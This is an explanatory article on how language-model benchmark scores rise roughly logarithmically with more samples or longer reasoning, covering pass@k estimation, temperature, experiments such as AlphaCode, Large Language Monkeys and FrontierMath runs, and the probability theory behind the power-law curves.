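# Logarithmic returns to more samples and longer thinking in AI models

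## Samples, thinking tokens, coverage and logarithmic scales

Test-time compute is the computation a language model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. A user can increase it by running the model many times on the same problem or by letting it reason longer before it answers. Both usually raise scores on tests of mathematics, programming and science, and the gains are often logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in attempts or length adding roughly the same number of percentage points. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found that the share of problems solved at least once often grew this way as the number of attempts rose by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's product announcement *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports a similar pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions as the model used more thinking.

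### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each draw affects everything that follows, so two runs on the same prompt can diverge within a sentence, and only one may reach the right answer. A sample, or attempt, is one complete, independent try at a problem. For an agent, which is a model that works through many steps with tools, a sample is one whole run.

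A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. The software divides each logit ℓ by the temperature T before the conversion, so that token i has probability

exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T).

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probabilities are about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at T = 2 they are about 47%, 33% and 19%. At T = 0 the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so every run gives the same text and extra samples add nothing.

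The best temperature depends on how many attempts the model gets. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained further on public code. For one small version, the best temperature was 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred. A higher temperature makes each attempt a little worse on average, but it also makes the attempts more varied, so they are less likely to repeat the same mistake, and only one of the hundred has to succeed.

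Temperature can also affect which problems a model solves at all. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. With 1,024 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.6, the model solved 60% of the problems at least once. Pooling samples from thirteen temperatures between 0 and 1.2 raised the figure to 73.3%, or four more problems. A curve of success against attempts therefore depends on the model's settings as well as the model. Experimenters cannot always choose those settings. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature a user supplies, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

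### More attempts or a longer one

Reasoning models write out intermediate work before their final answer. The tokens in that work are called reasoning tokens, and the model generates them one at a time, as it does the answer. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a problem usually takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. OpenAI hides these tokens from the user but bills for them as output. In the guide's example usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens. Developers can influence the number with an effort setting, which on some models ranges from "none" to "xhigh", or limit it with a token budget, which caps the tokens the model may use on one task.

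A token budget is a maximum, and models often stop before reaching it. Anthropic notes that Claude generally did so in its mathematics test. A chart of accuracy against the budget allowed can therefore look different from a chart of accuracy against the tokens used. Studies also differ in what they count toward the budget. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, include reasoning tokens, answer tokens and every further call to the model to criticise or choose among answers.

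Lengthening one run uses serial compute, and adding separate runs uses parallel compute. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) distinguishes serial methods, in which later computation builds on earlier results, from parallel methods, in which the runs are independent. A long run can notice and repair an error, or use a partial result as the basis for the next step. However, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a single run that starts from a misconception can recover only by revising itself. A fresh attempt escapes the misconception but loses whatever the first attempt got right. Separate attempts can run at the same time, which reduces waiting time.

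*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports a competitive programming experiment that started from a model scoring about 0.34 with a single answer of some 60,000 tokens. At 160,000 tokens, refining answers in sequence raised accuracy to about 0.49 and generating them in parallel raised it to about 0.45, though the parallel version finished sooner. Combining the two gave the best results. Some search methods instead score unfinished answers and extend only the promising ones. Hariri and colleagues warn against treating all these procedures as interchangeable uses of one "budget", since they fail in different ways.

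### Coverage and pass@k

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the samples drawn is correct. Its expected value with k samples per problem is pass@k, so pass@1 is the ordinary single-attempt success rate. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Chen and colleagues show three problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming tasks, on which one Codex model had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By this formula, ten attempts raise the chance of solving the second problem to 84%, while a hundred attempts raise the chance of solving the third only to 39%. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

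A benchmark's pass@k is the average of these separate curves, and it can rank models differently from pass@1. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with three problems. A model with success rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 has a pass@1 of 53%, and a model with rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25 has a pass@1 of 13%. With a hundred attempts, the first model reaches about 70% and the second 99.8%, because the first still usually fails on its hardest problem. Problems that a model almost never solves in a single attempt form the hard tail of a set, and at large k they account for nearly all the missing coverage.

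In practice nobody knows p, so experimenters have to estimate pass@k from a finite number of samples. The simplest method is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems solved, but the result is noisy. Chen and colleagues drew more samples than they needed, 200 per problem for values of k up to 100. For a problem with N samples, c of them correct, they computed

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

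and averaged the result over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one.

If N = 10, c = 2 and k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three samples from the ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight wrong ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%. Plugging the observed success rate of 0.2 into the earlier formula gives a lower figure, 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, because it amounts to drawing three samples from the ten with replacement, so the same wrong answer can be drawn twice and count as two failures.

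The combinatorial estimate is unbiased, so it is right on average over many batches of samples, but it can be wrong for any one batch. If the model's true success rate were exactly 20%, the true pass@3 would be 48.8%, and the 53.3% from this batch would be too high. A batch with one correct sample would give an estimate of 30%, and a batch with none would give zero. The average over all possible batches is 48.8%, whereas the plug-in formula averages only 45.1% over the same batches. Chen and colleagues found that the plug-in formula still gives too low an estimate on average even when N is more than five times k. Since this shortfall shrinks as N grows, a laboratory that uses the plug-in formula can appear to have a better model simply by drawing more samples.

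The unbiased formula needs at least k samples per problem, and *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that no unbiased estimator exists with fewer. Estimating pass@10,000 from 100 samples per problem therefore requires an assumption about how success rates vary across problems.

A similar-looking metric, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, so it suits work in which every run has to be right. Pass@k suits a search in which one success is enough. On a problem with an 80% success rate, pass@3 is 99.2% and pass^3 is 51.2%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) note in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* that the plug-in shortcut overstates pass^k, whereas it understates pass@k.

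### Reading a logarithmic axis

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so the step from 1 to 10 samples is as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Charts of test-time compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis and an ordinary vertical one. Researchers in this field call a straight rising line on such a chart log-linear growth. The name can mislead because, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out, "log-linear" more commonly refers to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. On a test-time compute chart, a straight line means that compute must grow exponentially to produce constant gains.

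The table compares three kinds of growth, each starting from a coverage of 4% with one sample. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Samples | Log-linear (20 points more per tenfold) | Power law (doubles per tenfold) | Exponential approach (every problem has p = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 24% | 8% | 33.5% |
| 100 | 44% | 16% | 98.3% |
| 1,000 | 64% | 32% | over 99.9% |
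| 10,000 | 84% | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 104% (impossible) | 128% (impossible) | over 99.9% |

In the log-linear column, going from 44% to 64% takes 900 more samples, nine times the number already drawn. The next 20 points take another 9,000, again nine times the total so far. Doubling the number of samples adds about 6 points anywhere on the line.

In a power law, multiplying the input by a constant factor multiplies the output by a constant factor. The curve bends upward when only the horizontal axis is logarithmic and is straight when both axes are. If every problem is equally hard, coverage approaches 100% exponentially, because each additional sample removes the same fraction of the remaining failures, 4% in this example. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, this gives a steep S-curve that climbs from 20% to 80% between about 5 and 39 samples. Real benchmark curves are often far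 more gradual.

Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so neither log-linear growth nor a power law in coverage can continue indefinitely. Forethought observes that the published curves are S-shaped over a wide enough range and look fairly straight from about 20% to about 80%, where most of the gains occur. A power law can stay within the limit if it describes the share of problems left unsolved. If that share is 96% after one sample and halves with every tenfold increase in samples, it falls to 48%, 24%, 12% and 6%, and coverage rises by less each time. Coverage may also level off well short of 100%. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) attributes such a plateau, where more compute brings little or no further gain, to the increasing compute that hard problems require. Once the easy problems have been solved, each new solution often takes exponentially more compute.

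Cutting the compute used per sample to a tenth shifts a method's curve sideways by one tenfold step but leaves its slope unchanged, so each further gain still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. When comparing two methods on the same chart, Forethought regards a steeper slope or a higher plateau as stronger evidence of progress than a sideways shift. It also warns against inferring too much from a straight line. OpenAI's first chart of accuracy against test-time compute for its o1 reasoning model had no numbers on the horizontal axis, and its shape was hard to tell apart from that of plain repeated sampling.

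### Coverage and delivered performance

A user with a hundred candidate answers usually needs one. Coverage gives the success rate on the assumption that someone, or something, picks out a correct candidate whenever there is one. A verifier is anything that judges whether a sample is correct, such as a proof checker, a set of unit tests or another model, and an oracle verifier is never wrong. Yang and colleagues write the relation for any method that submits one of its candidates as

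final success rate = coverage × probability of choosing a correct candidate when one exists.

With an oracle verifier, the second factor is 1 and the two rates are equal. Proof checkers come close to this, as do unit tests to the extent that they catch every faulty program. With other selection methods, the gap between the two rates can be wide. Chen and colleagues drew a hundred samples per problem from Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct stand-alone functions. Choosing whichever sample passed the unit tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the model solved 44.5%, or about 57% of the problems for which a correct sample was available. This was still better than the 37.7% that Codex-S solved with a single sample per problem.

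Drawing more samples never lowers coverage, because a problem counts as covered once any sample is correct. It can lower the final success rate, though, because an imperfect verifier may select one of the additional wrong answers.

Coverage can overstate ability even with a perfect answer key, because a key that checks only the final answer also accepts lucky guesses. Wu and colleagues increased the number of attempts by Qwen3-4B on each AIME 2025 problem, where every answer is a whole number, from 1,024 to 13,312. The model produced correct final answers to problems it had not solved before. The researchers then used GPT-5 to compare the reasoning behind these answers with human-written solutions, and none of them passed this check.

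## Experiments that sample a model thousands of times

### AlphaCode and the ARC puzzles

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generated up to a million programs for each programming contest problem. To vary the programs, its developers had it write half in Python and half in C++, and they put random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt. They allowed it only ten submissions per problem, to imitate a real contest. AlphaCode therefore discarded every program that failed the example tests in the problem statement, about 99% of the total. It then grouped the rest by their output on further test inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest.

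With 1,000 samples, the best version solved 21.0% of the problems in a validation set. It solved 26.2% with 10,000 samples, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. The first two tenfold increases each added more than five points, and the last added 2.4. The developers describe the growth as approximately log-linear, bending slightly downward at high sample counts under the ten-submission limit.

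Two years later, *Getting 50 SOTA on ARC AGI with GPT 4o* (Greenblatt, 2024) reported a similar pattern on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and chose one that reproduced all the examples. This method reached 50% on puzzles from the public test set. GPT-4o alone had scored about 5% on ARC-AGI, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

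Some of that improvement came from better prompts and from having the model revise its faulty programs. With one prompt and no revision, each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points, or ten per tenfold increase. Greenblatt estimated that the full method would need about two million programs per puzzle to reach 70%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a different ARC-AGI test set, and 87.5% with 172 times the compute, according to ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). The difference works out to about five points per tenfold increase in compute.

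### Ten thousand samples on five tasks

Brown and colleagues set out to measure the effect systematically, with the same procedure on several tasks and many models. They used these five sets of problems:

| Task | Problems | Samples per problem | Test of correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 128 | 10,000 | Final answer matches the key |
| MATH (harder word problems) | 128 | 10,000 | Final answer matches the key |
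| MiniF2F-MATH (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean) | 130 | 10,000 | Proof checker accepts the proof |
| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 140 | 10,000 | Program passes the test cases |
| SWE-bench Lite (real issues from GitHub, a site for software projects) | 300 | 250 | Edited code passes the project's unit tests |

Attempts at a problem were independent, used the same settings and got no feedback from the checker. They differed only through random sampling, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.6 on the first four tasks and 1.6 on SWE-bench Lite. On that task, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct was an agent with tools to navigate and edit a codebase. On the other tasks the models wrote short answers, of at most 512 tokens for a word problem and 200 for a Lean proof. The experiment therefore measured the results of many brief attempts, without the long reasoning of current models.

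On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average of about 17 points per tenfold increase. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. GPT-4o outperformed the Llama and DeepSeek models on every task when each model had one attempt, but all of these weaker models exceeded GPT-4o's single-attempt score when given enough attempts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered 82.9% of the MATH problems with 100 samples and 98.4% with 10,000.

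Brown and colleagues then repeated the MATH and CodeContests experiments with a wider range of models, from Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters, to Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 70 billion. Some of the weakest models improved the most. On CodeContests, Gemma-2B went from a pass@1 of 0.02% to a coverage of 7.1% (ten of the 140 problems) with 10,000 samples. On MATH, Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57%.

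Lucky guesses may account for part of that last figure, since the MATH test checks only the final answer. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning in 105 correct samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K and judged it valid in 96. On problems that the model solved in at most a tenth of its attempts, 11 of 15 samples had valid reasoning, and three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key. These results suggest that Llama's correct answers on easy problems mostly come from valid reasoning, but they are weaker evidence about Pythia-160M, a model about fifty times smaller, on harder problems. Coverage on the Lean and programming tasks is better evidence of ability, because a whole proof or program is much harder to get right by chance.

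The programming tests also had faults. Brown and colleagues found 34 issues in SWE-bench Lite (11.3%) whose tests could pass the same code on one run and fail it on another. They ran the tests for these issues eleven times and took the majority result. Leaving the issues out did not change the trend. On CodeContests, the tests sometimes rejected correct programs. Of 122 problems that came with Python solutions, 35 had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests.

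Faulty questions matter more as the number of samples grows, because they make up a larger share of the unsolved problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved every GSM8K problem but one within 10,000 attempts, and that problem's answer key was wrong. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues removed it from the samples they released for *Monkey Business*.

### The fitted formula

A straight line cannot describe coverage over the whole range, so Brown and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

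c ≈ exp(a·kᵇ),

where c is coverage as a fraction, k is the number of samples, and a and b are negative constants that differ by model and task. With one sample, the formula gives c = exp(a), so a fixes the single-attempt success rate. As k grows, kᵇ shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%, at a speed that depends on b. The researchers call this an exponentiated power law, because the logarithm of coverage follows a power law. Every tenfold increase in samples multiplies that logarithm by the same factor, 10ᵇ.

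The SWE-bench Lite results can illustrate how this curve comes to look straight. A curve of this form that passes through 15.9% at one sample and 56% at 250 has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives the following values:

| Samples | Coverage on the curve | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | |
| 10 | 32% | 16 points |
| 100 | 50% | 17 points |
| 1,000 | 65% | 15 points |
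| 10,000 | 76% | 12 points |
| 100,000 | 85% | 8 points |

Over the first three tenfold increases in attempts, the gains are so similar that a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis would show almost a straight line. The bend becomes obvious only well beyond the 250 attempts the researchers made.

On such a chart, any curve of this form is steepest at a coverage of 1/e, or about 37%, and its slope stays within a fifth of the maximum between about 17% and 60%. The increase in samples needed to go from 17% to 60% depends on b. In the SWE-bench Lite example, it is a factor of about 400. With b = −0.1, it would be a factor of about 250,000, and the curve would look nearly straight across more than five orders of magnitude.

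The formula only summarises the measurements, which result from how success rates vary from problem to problem. Brown and colleagues note that their fits are less exact than the laws that relate a model's training compute to its prediction error. Because the formula always approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, it cannot account for problems that a model will never solve.

### Curves within a model family

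Models from the same family had coverage curves of similar shape, but at different horizontal positions on the logarithmic axis. Brown and colleagues checked this by shifting each model's curve left until it started at the family's highest single-attempt score. The shifted curves largely overlapped.

A sideways shift on this axis means the weaker model needs a fixed multiple of the stronger model's samples at every level of coverage. Suppose a large model covers 40% of a set with 10 samples and 60% with 100. If a smaller model from the same family needs 500 samples to cover 40%, it will need about 5,000 to cover 60%. In the fitted formula, the two models have the same b but different values of a.

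AlphaCode's developers had reported a different pattern, with steeper curves for larger models. Without the grouping step, their 9-billion and 41-billion-parameter models both solved 16.9% of the validation problems with 1,000 samples. With a million samples, the smaller model solved 30.1% and the larger one 31.8%. A sideways shift cannot produce this result, because two rising curves of the same shape that meet at one point must be identical. However, the gap is small, and these scores also depend on which ten programs the system chose to submit. Brown and colleagues based their finding on coverage alone, but only for three model families and two tasks.

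### Exceptions to the pattern

The formula fit worst on the Lean proofs of MiniF2F-MATH, where the curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct visibly departed from it. Coverage on that task still increased with more samples.

Repeated sampling failed for the Pythia family on CodeContests. All eight Pythia models, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the problems with 10,000 samples per problem, or 1.4 million programs per model. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code than that of Llama or Gemma. On MATH, however, Pythia-160M made one of the largest gains in the study, so the benefit of extra samples depends on the combination of model and task.

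A model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually produce a correct program for every problem, bringing its coverage to 100%, but this may take far too many samples to be practical. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row on a problem, its true success rate is probably below 0.03%, but it is impossible to tell from the failures alone whether the rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

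### Repeated runs on FrontierMath

Stronger models' scores can also level off, and after far fewer attempts. The most detailed evidence comes from FrontierMath, a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate questions to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research level. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

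*Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Each attempt had a budget of about a million tokens, so it could be far longer than any attempt in the experiments of Brown and colleagues. Epoch AI also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web.

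| Runs | GPT-5 coverage | Gain from doubling | ChatGPT Agent coverage | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | | 27% | |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 34% | 6.9 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points | 40% | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points | 45% | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points | 49% | 4.0 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points | | |

The gains shrank with every doubling of the number of runs, so growth in coverage was slower than log-linear. The formula of Brown and colleagues, in which each doubling multiplies the logarithm of coverage by a constant factor, does not fit the GPT-5 results well either. The factor was 0.86 for the first doubling and 0.96 for the last. If it had stayed at 0.86, GPT-5 would have covered about 56% of the problems after 32 runs.

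GPT-5's gains fell by about one percentage point per doubling. Epoch AI extended that trend and estimated that its coverage would level off below 50%. As a check, the researcher picked ten problems that no model had solved and ran GPT-5 another 100 times on each. It solved none of them. This rules out a large stock of problems just beyond the reach of 32 attempts, but even the combined 132 attempts can easily miss rare successes. In Epoch AI's example, a problem requires ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. The model would then solve it about once in 1,024 attempts, and would fail all 132 attempts 88% of the time. Epoch AI also acknowledges that coverage might keep rising very slowly without limit.

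At least one model solved 165 of the 290 problems (57%) across all the runs Epoch AI had. The models largely solved the same problems. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other set of runs had solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14 such problems, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI estimated that all the models of that time could together solve at most 70% of the problems, even with a generous allowance for further runs.

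Of the remaining 30% of problems, Epoch AI allowed for 10% being faulty and concluded that those models probably could not solve the other 20%. The real share of faulty problems was much higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a new version of the benchmark, released in June 2026, corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, together about 43% of the original 300 in those tiers. When the answer key is wrong, a model gets no credit for the correct answer, however many times it is sampled. Errors in the benchmark therefore probably caused some of the flattening in 2025. It is hard to tell how much, because a model may still give the expected answer to a badly worded question.

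### What later models solved

Epoch AI's estimate applied to the models of October 2025, and Epoch AI expected their successors to score 70% in a single run within the first half of 2026. A fair comparison uses the original version of the problems, including their faults. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 of that version. GPT-5.4 Pro therefore reached in one run a score that Epoch AI had thought GPT-5 would not reach with any number of runs. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the rest, a difference that is not statistically significant.

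Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that in 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six of the benchmark's 48 private problems in each of two runs, and eight across both. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 15 in one run. These were 11 of the 13 problems that some model had solved before and four that none had, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Most of the new model's score therefore came from reliably solving problems that earlier models had solved at least once between them. Repeated runs of an older model may help predict which problems the next one will solve at the first attempt.

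Across ten extra runs, GPT-5.4 solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once, including one that no earlier model had solved. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki wrote that problem. His report *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, written with the help of Claude Code, examines eleven independent attempts by a model at a problem with seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt gave the right answer, though together the attempts covered most of the solution. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 71% chance of success on each would produce one correct answer in eleven attempts on average.

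On the corrected benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Both scores are well above the 70% ceiling, but they overstate the progress since 2025 because the corrections had raised other models' scores too. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry's article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's Tier 4 score as 98%.

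The same announcement includes a small repeated-sampling result on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and about 69% within four. The three extra attempts removed 93% of Astra's failures but only about 29% of Sol's. Most of Astra's failures were on tasks it could solve some of the time, whereas most of Sol's were on tasks it did not solve in four attempts.

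## Mathematical explanations of the curve

For any single problem, simple probability predicts much faster progress than benchmarks show. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 5%, this chance is 60% after ten attempts, 0.6% after a hundred and practically zero after a thousand. Yet the average failure rate across a benchmark can fall so slowly that halving it takes ten times as many attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

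Their answer is that the problems differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a set has four problems, with success rates of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%. Average coverage is 13.9% with one attempt, 36.4% with ten, 60.9% with a hundred and 84.7% with a thousand. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds between 22 and 25 points, even though each problem follows its own exponential curve, because the curves rise at different numbers of attempts. The third problem, for example, goes from a 5% chance of being solved with ten attempts to 39% with a hundred and 99% with a thousand. By then the first two are also almost certain to be solved, so any further gains come mostly from the fourth.

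### From single problems to a power law

A benchmark has many more problems than four, so it is convenient to describe them by a density f(p), which gives the relative number of problems at each success rate. Averaging over the density gives

pass@k = 1 − ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp.

The integral is the average failure rate after k attempts. For small p, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), which is nearly 1 when p is far below 1/k and nearly 0 when p is far above it. The average failure rate is therefore roughly the share of problems with success rates below 1/k, so at large k it depends only on the problems with success rates closest to zero.

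Schaeffer and colleagues prove two theorems about those problems. In the first, the density near zero behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. For large k, average failure is then approximately

1 − pass@k ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

which is a power law. Γ is the gamma function, a continuous version of the factorial, and Γ(b) is just a constant here. The main step of the proof is a change of variable, which *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also uses. Replacing (1 − p)ᵏ with e^(−kp) and writing u = kp gives

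∫ C·p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1)·e^(−u) du,

and the integral on the right is the definition of Γ(b). The rest of the proof shows that the approximations make no difference at large k.

The exponent b is smaller when more problems have success rates close to zero. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1), so doubling the number of samples roughly halves it. With b = 0.3, halving the failure rate takes 2^(1/0.3), or about ten, times as many samples.

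The second theorem is the converse. If average failure falls as A·k^(−b), the density near zero must behave like (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1). The proof requires a reasonably smooth density and no group of problems with a success rate of exactly zero. Under these conditions, independent attempts produce a power law at large k if and only if the density has this shape near zero.

### Evidence from the Pythia models

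Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on samples Brown and colleagues had drawn from the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems. The curves for individual problems fell exponentially, while the average followed a power law. The exponential curves are weak evidence for the explanation, because the unbiased estimator of pass@k produces a nearly exponential curve from any problem's count of successes.

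Most problems had very low success rates, and even the highest were often only 1% to 10%. A smooth distribution with a power-law tail fitted these rates well. The exponents that the researchers calculated from this distribution closely matched those they got by fitting the coverage curves directly. They then used this connection to build a forecasting method.

The fitted exponent b rose with every increase in the size of the Pythia model, from 0.194 at 70 million parameters to 0.370 at 12 billion. In the formula of Brown and colleagues, b determines how fast the negative logarithm of coverage shrinks as samples are added. This quantity is almost equal to the failure rate when coverage is high. Halving it takes about 36 times as many samples for the smallest model and 6.5 times as many for the largest. Larger models therefore gain more from each multiplication of samples, and they also start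 from higher coverage. These results conflict with the finding of Brown and colleagues that curves within a model family differ mainly by a sideways shift, which would leave b unchanged.

Most of the tail cannot be observed, because a long run of failures does not show how low a success rate is. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding problems does not solve this. With n attempts at each problem, even an unlimited number of problems would reveal only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, and many different tails fit the same n averages. The theorems hold as k approaches infinity, so applying them to a real benchmark means assuming that the observed part of the distribution continues smoothly towards zero.

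They also leave open why difficulty is distributed this way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a range of difficulty and avoid sets that are far too easy or far too hard. Their second conjecture is that researchers are more likely to write about curves that show a striking pattern.

### A distribution that gives a nearly straight line

A power law in the failure rate does not by itself give a straight line on a chart of coverage against the logarithm of k. An even spread of difficulty on a logarithmic scale comes much closer. Suppose success rates run from 0.0001 to 1, with a quarter of the problems in each tenfold range: 0.0001 to 0.001, 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 1. Within each range, they are again evenly spread on the logarithmic scale. The integral then gives these values:

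| Samples | Coverage | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Coverage if every problem had the average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | | 10.9% |
| 10 | 31.8% | 20.9 points | 68.3% |
| 100 | 56.2% | 24.4 points | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 80.2% | 24.0 points | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 17.4 points | over 99.9% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 2.4 points | over 99.9% |

Each tenfold increase in k lowers the threshold 1/k by a factor of ten and puts another quarter of the problems above it, so coverage rises by about 25 percentage points. The gains are smaller at the ends because the threshold is not sharp. A problem with a success rate of exactly 1/k has about a 63% chance of being solved within k attempts, and one with a tenth of that rate still has a chance of nearly 10%.

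The last column illustrates a general result that Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With more than one attempt, a set of problems with unequal success rates always has lower coverage than a set with the same average rate in which all problems are equally hard. Extra attempts at easy problems are mostly wasted, and this loss outweighs the benefit of their higher success rate on the first attempt. Putting a model's average score into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ can therefore greatly overestimate pass@100.

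A coverage curve is thus roughly a cumulative chart of problem difficulty. *DecompRL* (2026) makes this explicit by measuring difficulty as the logarithm of the average number of attempts needed for a first success (1/p). On this scale, the curve that Brown and colleagues fitted is the cumulative form of a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use to describe the largest of many random quantities. One possible interpretation is that each problem is difficult in several ways and the worst of them determines how hard it is overall, but other distributions can produce similar curves.

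The slope of the line depends on both the model and the benchmark. In the example, it is about 25 points per tenfold increase in samples because difficulty spans four tenfold ranges. If difficulty spanned eight, the slope would be about half as steep. A benchmark designer could also change the slope for the same model by removing problems. Removing the quarter of problems with success rates above 10% would leave three ranges, and the gain between 100 and 1,000 samples would rise from 24 points to 32. A slope of 25 points on one benchmark and 15 on another therefore does not show that the model is better at using extra attempts on the first.

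Although the line in this example is nearly straight, the failure rate does not follow a power law at large k. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that it eventually falls exponentially, because no problem has a success rate below 0.0001. In the last row of the table, it drops from 2.4% to almost nothing. A nearly straight line through the middle of the chart requires a wide, fairly even spread of difficulty, while a power law at large k requires a tail of hard problems whose success rates extend all the way to zero. Real benchmarks may meet either condition, both or neither.

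### When the power law fails

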